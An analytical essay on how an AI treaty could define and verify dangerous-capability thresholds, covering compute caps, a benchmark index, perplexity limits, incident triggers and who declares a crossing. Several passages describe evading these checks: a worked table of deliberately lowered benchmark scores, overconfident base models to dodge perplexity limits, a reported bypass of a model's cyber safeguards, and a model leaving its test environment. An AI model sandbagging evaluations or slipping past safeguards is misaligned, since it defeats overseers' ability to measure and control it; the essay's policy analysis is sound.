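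Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they weaken a compute cap without anyone evading it. If they halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, then after two years a cap of 10²⁵ operations would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the parties signed. According to thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

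MIRI's draft tries to solve this by also banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That addresses the cause, but inspectors would have to look for banned research as well as data centres. MIRI thinks its agreement would be enough if governments adopted it today, but accepts that new development methods could weaken it.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the figure by delegated act, which is faster than amending the law. Whether the figure should rise or fall is debatable. If the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which use more and more compute, and that is a reason to raise it. The figure is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

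### An index of general ability

Article 51 also allows benchmarks as evidence of high-impact capabilities but doesn't name any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) offers a way to combine several benchmarks into one number. The three wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and according to a notice in the study, it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

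Their method relies on the fact that models that do well on one general test tend to do well on others. They collected scores for 33 models on four public tests:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes
- MATH-level-5, the most difficult level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, fairly simple programming tasks

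They first rescaled the scores so that no test counted for more just because its results were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The best combination captured 69 per cent, and the authors interpret it as general capability. In terms of the original scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, it is:

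index = 2.60*M* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*L* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

Here *M* is the score on MMLU-Pro, *G* the score on GPQA-diamond, *L* the score on MATH-level-5 and *H* the score on HumanEval.

A regulator would choose a reference model and use its index as the threshold. The study illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose index is 0.99. A model with perfect scores would reach 4.90, and the best model in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 3.11.

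Suppose a company's model is somewhat better than GPT-4o, and the company deliberately gives up five percentage points on two of the tests:

| Test | Honest score | Contribution to the index | Reduced score | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.72 | 1.872 | 0.72 | 1.872 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.50 | 1.635 | 0.45 | 1.472 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.52 | 1.196 | 0.47 | 1.081 |
| HumanEval | 0.90 | 1.782 | 0.90 | 1.782 |
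| Constant | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| **Index** | | **1.235** | | **0.957** |

The honest scores put the model above the threshold, at about 1.24, and the reduced scores put it below, at about 0.96. The company could get the same result by lowering only the GPQA-diamond score by eight points, since that test has the largest weight.

Rounding the formula's weights can change whether a model meets the threshold. GPT-4o defines the threshold, yet it appears to miss it when its scores are entered into the formula as printed, which gives an index of 0.98. The paper used the unrounded weights to calculate 0.99 and shortened them for display. A treaty would have to print the weights in full.

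If each government had access to the model, it could repeat the whole index measurement within weeks, an advantage over both a secret cyber test and a count of chips. The four tests are public, and the authors suggest excluding or shortening any that costs more than about $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days to set up and run. But public questions can end up in a model's training data, so they also suggest hidden test sets.

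Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by adding random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the scores, which changed the order of 23 of the 528 pairs of models. Dropping any one test disturbed the ranking no more than that. This is good evidence that the index separates strong models from weak ones, but a treaty would use it to decide whether a model lies just above or just below a threshold. Mistral Large, a French model, had an index of 0.94, and four more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

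The study's data also contain some obvious errors, as its authors warn. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model, came third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model, implausibly has a higher mathematics score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because the authors estimated a few missing scores statistically. They present the study as a proof of concept that a regulator would have to repeat much more rigorously.

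To save money, they suggest testing in stages. Testing would stop for a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro, or below both 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5. These thresholds are only illustrative, but a first stage of this kind can miss a model with a high index. A specialised model with 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 90 per cent on the other three tests would have an index of 3.21, higher than any model in the study, yet its testing would end after MMLU-Pro.

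A developer could sandbag by training a model to do badly or by testing a good model badly. The study proposes several safeguards:

- detailed rules for running each test, including the number of runs and how the model may reason
- a ban on training with the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score
- statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect breaches of that ban
- priority for the regulator's result if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the developer's stated method

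The paper also predicts that reputation will help, because a company that deliberately lowers its scores makes its product look worse. This should work fairly well for a chatbot company competing for customers, but it would do nothing for a model that a government keeps secret, which is probably the one that government's rival most wants to measure.

The authors want experts to review the tests, the threshold and the testing rules every six months. They would remove a test once the three most capable models scored within one percentage point of its ceiling, and they thought some of the four tests were already close to saturation. The regulator could lower the ceiling to allow for errors in the answer key. Without that discretion, a test with 5 per cent faulty questions might never meet the rule for removal, even after it had become useless.

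The threshold would also rise as the best models improve. By July 2025 the paper already described OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. A model could therefore lose its high-impact status without changing. That makes sense under the AI Act, which concerns the most advanced models. In a treaty about danger, it would mean lifting restrictions on a model because its competitors had become more dangerous.

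A treaty would need a fixed threshold for danger, which the index alone can't provide. It combines general knowledge, mathematics and simple programming, and none of its tests measures whether a model can break into a network or guide someone through laboratory work. Two models with the same index score could differ greatly in both abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves note that adding coding tests to an assessment of biological capabilities would not be effective.

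The Commission could adopt benchmarks under the same power that lets it change the compute figure. The AI Act Service Desk's text from July 2026, a year after the study, contains no benchmark, formula or reference model, so the index had not become part of Article 51 by then.

### Perplexity

Developers first train most large AI models to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. They then use further training, called post-training, to make the base model a useful assistant or improve its reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to measure base models by perplexity and agree on industry-wide perplexity limits.

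To calculate it, testers give a base model a text that it has not seen. At each point they record the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average surprise over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI uses text from its own private codebase and reports log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, which are usual in the field, some of the values in the debate convert as follows:

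| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown, but "transformative" |

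Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction, and that later training and prompting draw them out. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrain abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. This is an advantage over a treaty about network attacks, which would have no effect if the next model were dangerous in some other way.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete standard. One possible standard is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. The proposal has the same structure as companies' earlier if-then commitments, with perplexity in place of a dangerous capability. PYMNTS, a business news site, points out that he set no first limit or date.

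A limit on log-perplexity might not last long at the recent pace. OpenAI published values for 13 models, and METR staff fitted a line with one bend to them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would need 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate.

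The bend is less certain than it looks in the figures, since it depends on a handful of recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that it may be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) saw the main news as a closed laboratory finally publishing evidence that pretraining was still improving.

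Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own proposal:

- laboratories use different evaluation texts and train on different data, so their figures are hard to compare
- perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about
- it misses improvements outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning
- nobody knows the lowest value that a perfect model could reach

#### Whether laboratories can compare their figures

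Log-perplexities are hard to compare partly because they are averages per token, and laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of code equally well, with a total surprise of 2.4. If one laboratory's software divides the passage into three tokens and the other's into four, the models have log-perplexities of 0.80 and 0.60. That gap is almost as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. A developer whose model is close to a limit could move its score away from the limit by switching to longer tokens.

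Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the proposal and suggested correcting it by having laboratories report bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the text's length in bytes. Both models in the example would then get the same score. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokens, so their figures are comparable.

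That is encouraging, but Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test text a special case, and Beijing could hardly accept a treaty limit that depends on an American company's private code. Even if measured in bits per byte, scores would still depend on the choice of text. A model trained mostly on Chinese literature might predict OpenAI's code badly and still be very capable. Pachocki acknowledges that code is similarly a poor test of his company's early models because of what they were trained on.

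The two governments could instead collect new text in several languages and fields after a model's training ends, so that the developer could not have trained on it. An inspector would still need the base model and the probability it assigns to each token. The public sees only the finished product, so an outsider can't check the perplexity figure without the developer's help.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures when thezvi wrote about the proposal. The company has said it prefers capability evaluations, and thezvi suggests US securities law may have prevented it from publishing, because it was in a restricted period after selling shares to the public. A treaty would need to override such rules, or at least let companies report to a government in confidence.

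#### What a lower number means

Perplexity can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose two models make yes-or-no predictions. The first is right 80 per cent of the time and always assigns its prediction a probability of 80 per cent, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.50. The second is right 85 per cent of the time but always assigns its prediction a probability of 99 per cent. Its log-perplexity is 0.70, which is worse, because perplexity heavily penalises confident errors.

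Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, ten months before OpenAI's proposal. They show that perplexity favours a more confident new model only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. They also prove, for a common type of language model, that if the model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but is wrong. The proof doesn't show how common such sequences are, so it doesn't refute the broad trend that Pachocki describes. But the paper does suggest that a developer could also evade a limit by making its base model overconfident before the inspection and correcting this afterwards. Inspectors could guard against that by adjusting the model's confidence to its best level before measuring its perplexity.

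The link between a particular value and a particular danger is much weaker. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted it. A government that wanted to stop models before they could attack networks would therefore not know where to set the limit. It could only choose a value somewhat below the most advanced model's and treat everything below it as unknown.

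Even the size of an improvement is hard to interpret when the minimum is unknown. Some error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model could not know, for example, which of several suitable names a programmer would choose. If the lowest possible log-perplexity is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 37.5 per cent of the avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.68, the same fall removes 75 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so a treaty that allowed equal reductions in log-perplexity would permit increasingly dangerous jumps.

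#### Progress that perplexity misses

The strongest argument against using perplexity alone comes from OpenAI's own figures. As thezvi points out, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step, which made them far more capable without improving their perplexity. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

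In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap would slow progress. He compared reasoning models with public weights on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models whose base models had equal perplexity, scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result was much the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

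If this also holds for closed models, a strict cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that far from certain. A cap would also push developers to put their money and best researchers into post-training, which might advance faster than it did in his data. The slowdown could still be valuable if the parties used the extra time to improve monitoring, but they could not treat a model under the cap as safe.

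Developers could exploit the same gap. A company could leave most code out of pretraining, report a poor perplexity on code, and teach the model to program later. Pachocki accepts that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the phases of training. The treaty would have to define a base model so that the definition still applies after such changes, perhaps by requiring measurements at several points across all phases of training.

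At METR, Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, and asked other companies to publish theirs; Tenobrus was unsure that it was exactly the right metric for slowing development, but thought it much better than compute because it also reflects gains in efficiency. That is probably right for pretraining, because an algorithm that produces the same model with half the computing halves the compute figure but leaves perplexity unchanged. However, an outsider can estimate the number of chips from the size of a data centre, but can't estimate perplexity that way.

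### Waiting for an incident

Governments can still deny that a model is dangerous in practice, whatever its compute, benchmark index or perplexity. That would be much harder after a real attack, such as an AI system shutting down part of a country's power grid, with logs showing that no human directed it. Governments would no longer need to argue about the test's harness, the number of attempts or whether anybody was defending the network.

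The AI Act's definition of a serious incident offers some wording for such a trigger. It includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. A treaty could add a financial threshold or a specific event, such as an AI system gaining access to another party's government network without human direction.

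Governments have agreed on an incident trigger before. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify other states that might be affected if an accident has released, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety. States adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Its legal effect is modest because states only have to warn others and supply information, but the trigger doesn't depend on a forecast of how dangerous a reactor might become. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents has a similar purpose.

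An incident is easier to establish than a capability, but investigators still have to show that an AI system caused the damage, which model it was and how much a human helped. An attacker who runs a stolen copy on rented computers may leave little evidence, and the company that built the model may have the only useful logs. A state might also stage an attack and blame its rival's model. The clause would therefore need a duty to preserve records and some arrangement for sharing them.

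Incidents are also a poor measure of capability. A mediocre model could do great damage to a badly protected hospital, while a much stronger model that its developer secures well might do none. A long period without incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The biggest drawback of an incident trigger is that it operates after the harm. That may be acceptable for a data theft, since the parties can meet and tighten the rules before the next one, but it is too late for an epidemic that began with help from an AI model. A treaty could reduce the problem by including near misses, such as a model that leaves its test environment without doing damage. The incident OpenAI disclosed involving the Australian Medicare statistics service caused little known harm but still revealed something about control. However, near misses mostly happen inside companies, so discovering them depends on honest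 reporting.

### Compute decides who takes the test

A treaty could combine two measures, using training compute to decide which models the panel tests and a capability evaluation to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The two governments might agree, for example, that developers must register every training run above 10²⁴ operations. The panel would test each resulting model on the simulated networks, and the conference would have to meet only if a model scored above the threshold.

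Compute works fairly well for selecting which models to test. Registration can begin before training ends, when the panel still has time to prepare, and a wrong selection leads only to an unnecessary test. The panel can also ignore the thousands of small models that developers produce, which keeps its work manageable. Testing fewer harmless models reduces the chance of a false alarm.

The selection stage limits how well the whole system can work. If it selects 90 per cent of the models that have crossed the threshold, and the evaluation detects 80 per cent of those, the system catches 72 per cent. Even a perfect evaluation could not raise that share above 90 per cent. Governments should therefore set the compute figure well below the level at which they expect danger, and accept many unnecessary tests.

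The parties would also have to lower the registration threshold regularly. Suppose that building a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations when the treaty enters into force, and that this amount halves every eight months. If registration were required at 10²⁴ operations, the tenfold margin would last about 27 months. After that, a developer could build a dangerous model without having to register it. A fixed schedule of reductions in the annex, which the parties could slow by agreement, would be safer than requiring a new decision for each reduction.

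Other evidence could trigger tests of models that fall below a compute threshold. A serious incident should lead to a test of the model involved, whatever its size. So should a surprisingly high benchmark index or low perplexity, since either suggests that the developer has found a way to do more with less computing. A state might object that its rival could use these grounds to demand tests of every commercially valuable model. The parties could limit such requests to a few a year, exempting those that follow an incident.

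The legal effect could also begin in stages. A developer whose model exceeds the compute figure would have to preserve the weights and give the panel access, but could continue training. If the panel found that the model had crossed the capability threshold, the developer would have to stop. This would protect developers from losing months of work because of a crude number, but it would give them time to make the model more dangerous while the panel is still testing. The treaty would need a deadline for the test and a rule that training pauses if the developer delays it.

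## Who declares a crossing, and how it can be contested

The example so far has assumed that a panel tests models and announces the results, but the two governments have not yet agreed to set one up. They could instead leave it to the company that built the model, one of the governments, or a political body such as a conference of the parties to declare a crossing. The company knows the most about the model and has the most to lose from an adverse finding. A rival government knows much less and may want a particular finding for reasons largely unrelated to the model.

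### When developers judge their own models

So far, AI companies have made nearly all the public determinations of whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI, for example, rates dangerous models High or Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it doesn't deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to require.

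OpenAI gave its first High ratings as precautions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cyber attack with GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's wording about Astra became firmer over 25 days. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. With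 the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections.

A treaty can require safeguards when tests show that a model "meets the threshold" or whenever they "cannot rule out" that it does, and this choice determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence leaves a 20 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards apply if the developer has to prove that it has not, but not if the accuser has to prove that it has. With current methods, a large share of cases will fall between proof of danger and proof of safety, so who bears the burden may matter more than the threshold itself.

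Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to test thoroughly, since a weak test rules out very little. But the developer may never be able to meet that burden. The UK AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If a finding of "cannot rule out" triggers restrictions under a treaty, the treaty therefore needs a deadline for replacing that finding with a firmer one. Otherwise, a temporary restriction could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

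Anthropic has used similar reasoning about weapons. Its policy sets one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In May 2025, under an earlier counterpart of CB-1, it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. In its June 2026 system card, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements may be true, because a model can help a capable team without helping it make something new. In a treaty dispute, however, each government would quote the statement that supported its case, and Anthropic's policy provides no outside body to choose between them.

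A company may also ignore a trigger when obeying it would hurt its business. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards in a policy rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is fairly strong evidence that a company will not keep a promise that hurts its business for long if its competitors have made no such promise. OpenAI, however, did slow its work on Astra after its August finding, although only 27 days passed between that finding and the release.

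A treaty would remove part of Anthropic's reason for changing its policy, because the most concerning competitors would have the same obligation. It would also prevent any one party from rewriting the trigger alone. Neither advantage helps if a strong competitor works in a country outside the treaty.

Developers' statements are still useful evidence, especially when they count against the developer. The treaty could require a test whenever a company says it cannot rule out a crossing, but it should not let a company's denial prevent a test.

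### When a government decides: June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both versions to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those it employed. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

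The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence. It rested on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries will obtain an item

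Lawyers disputed whether either provision reached this far. A user of an AI service receives answers but not the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule covers only certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on huge numbers of Fable's answers, which would transfer much of the technology without the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

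No published account of the letter says that it cited a test result. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Reuters did find something like a reason in its copy of the letter, the fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models. But this fear is about who might use a model, and the two provisions let the department act on it without publishing any measurement of what the model can do.

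The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass.

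Once Anthropic could study the report, it repeated the work with other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the report showed a gap in Fable's safeguards but no unusual capability. However, the accused company ran these tests itself, and the government published none to compare them with.

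The government may have had more evidence than it cited. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed, he said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that no other department had conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI later tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

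The company contested the order mainly by negotiating. Its technical staff met officials almost daily, and it trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick's letter listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return, including reporting malicious activity and working with the government on future releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew the order a week later, before any neutral body had decided whether the original evidence justified it.

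A government can act fast, which is valuable if the danger is real. But the two governments in the treaty example would not trust each other to act this way. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. That dispute doesn't prove that the June order had an improper motive, but it does mean that outsiders could not rule one out without published evidence. Rival states would be much more suspicious of each other.

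Governments can also get a developer to restrict access to a model without making any formal finding. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, and that OpenAI complied while objecting to the practice. Such a request leaves nothing for a court or a treaty partner to review.

The case also shows a gap in the treaty's definition of a crossing. Anthropic already knew that the model behind Fable had strong cyber abilities. The change on 12 June was in the government's confidence in the safeguards. A treaty that restricts the public release of dangerous models therefore needs a separate test for when a bypass of the safeguards matters. Anthropic proposes scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much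 work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability.

### When experts decide

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), would give the decision to national AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI. Models above a compute threshold would undergo audits during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Public testers would get deep access to the models and could require a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that the risks are below a stated level. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

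The proposal contains two different standards. The institutes should "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies if they determine that it does. The standards lead to different results when an institute is not convinced that a model is safe but also can't show that it is dangerous, which will be the case for most disputed models. Development should then probably stop under the first standard, but it can continue under the second.

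This gap comes from an old disagreement among people who design such proposals. Scholefield and colleagues report that Luca Righetti wants tests so realistic that a positive result would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial with people who have no training in biology. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do, although they concede that nobody yet knows how to do this fully for AI. In the nuclear industry, for example, the US goal is to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

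The institutes' independence is another difficulty. They do not sell AI models, so they have less reason than the companies to want a favourable result, but they belong to governments. The American one, CAISI, is part of the department that issued the June order. Scholefield and colleagues also found that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. The proposal has no voting rule for when the institutes disagree, and an American and a Chinese institute would probably disagree most often about the most important models.

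### When experts measure and states judge

Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 leaves the final judgment about what a detected event was to the member states. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories to detect seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles. The organisation in Vienna that runs this network analyses the data and sends the results to the states. The treaty has not entered into force, but most of the network is operating. When North Korea tested nuclear weapons, the organisation reported the time, place and size of each event, and governments drew their own conclusions.

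This arrangement protects the organisation's reputation, because it never has to accuse a member of cheating. The arrangement also gives every state the same data, which the United States and the Soviet Union lacked for most of their dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. But it would not settle the argument in the treaty example, because the governments there already have the same record of four successes in ten attempts and disagree about what it means.

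Under the test-ban treaty, a state that suspects a secret explosion can request an on-site inspection, but a political body, the Executive Council, must approve it with at least 30 of its 51 members in favor. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it within 12 hours. An accused state with many allies can therefore block an inspection far more easily under the test-ban treaty.

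In the example, a political body of two governments would give each a veto, so if they disagreed, the default would determine whether a finding took effect. The governments would do better to let a finding take effect unless both agree to set it aside, much as World Trade Organization members adopt dispute rulings unless all of them object. Politicians could then still prevent an absurd result, but the accused government could not block a finding alone.

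### The pandemic declaration of 2009

The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 shows what can happen when others attach expensive consequences to an expert finding. On 11 June that year, Margaret Chan, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared a pandemic after consulting a committee of experts. The new virus had met the condition for phase 6, the WHO's highest alert level, which required sustained outbreaks in communities in at least two regions of the world. The definition did not require the disease to be severe.

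Several European governments, including Britain and Germany, had signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect once the WHO declared phase 6. The illness turned out to be mild for most people, and governments were left with large stocks of unwanted vaccine. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of poor transparency, and journalists at the British Medical Journal reported that some of the experts behind its pandemic guidance had received money from drug companies. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from pressure, which made the suspicion worse.

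An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy and the lack of a good measure of severity. The declaration was correct under the WHO's definition, but that definition left out severity, which was what the governments that had to pay mostly cared about.

The drafters of an AI treaty could easily attach a legal effect that the panel's finding doesn't justify. If the panel finds only that a model took over thirty simulated networks, but the legal effect is the end of a treaty between great powers, people will attack the panel for a consequence it did not choose. The drafters should require the finding to cover whatever justifies the effect, including whether the networks had defenders. The experts' names and financial interests should be public from the start. Insurers, investors and national parliaments may attach further consequences to a finding,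 so the panel should expect pressure even when the only effect under the treaty is a meeting.

### How sure should the decider be?

The 2009 dispute was partly about whether it would have been worse to order vaccine that nobody needed or to wait while a deadly virus spread. An AI treaty can set its standard of proof in the same way, by comparing the harm of declaring a crossing wrongly with the harm of declaring it too late.

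Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, given all the evidence. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of missing a real crossing. If the panel acts, it makes a mistake only if the model has not crossed, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pM*. It should act when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

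The probability required before acting depends only on the ratio of *F*, the harm done by acting wrongly, to *M*, the harm done by wrongly failing to act. An unnecessary review conference wastes some diplomats' time. If missing a crossing would do 20 times as much harm, then *F* = 1 and *M* = 20, and the parties should meet once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If wrongly leaving the treaty would do as much harm as wrongly staying in it, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent. Criminal law sets a higher standard. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer, which makes *F* ten times *M* and implies a standard of about 91 per cent.

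*M* should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If a company has already published a model's weights, and a suspension would now prevent only a tenth of the damage, *M* falls from 20 to 2 and the standard rises from 5 to 33 per cent. The standard rises even though the world has become more dangerous, because there is less reason to impose a suspension that would prevent so little of the harm.

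The formula also shows why passing a test may not be enough. Suppose that the panel's experts think, before the test, that there is a 25 per cent chance that a model has crossed. The test detects 80 per cent of models that have crossed and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that have not. If the model passes, the chance that it has crossed is still

0.25 × 0.20 / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6 per cent

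This is above the 5 per cent standard, so the parties cannot rule out a crossing and should meet, even though the model passed.

Governments will disagree about how harmful a false alarm would be relative to a missed crossing, and about how dangerous the model probably was before the test. The state whose company built the model would suffer most of the harm from a false alarm, and its rival much of the harm from a missed crossing, so each has a motive to exaggerate the harm it would suffer. Governments should therefore agree on these figures when they sign, and write only the resulting number of successes into the treaty.

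One simple method treats every true success rate as equally likely before the test. For a threshold of 30 per cent and a test of 100 independent attempts, the standards then translate as follows. The costs for a temporary suspension are only illustrative.

| Legal effect | *F* | *M* | Probability needed | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the parties meet | 1 | 20 | about 5% | 23 |
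| training stops for up to 60 days | 1 | 4 | 20% | 26 |
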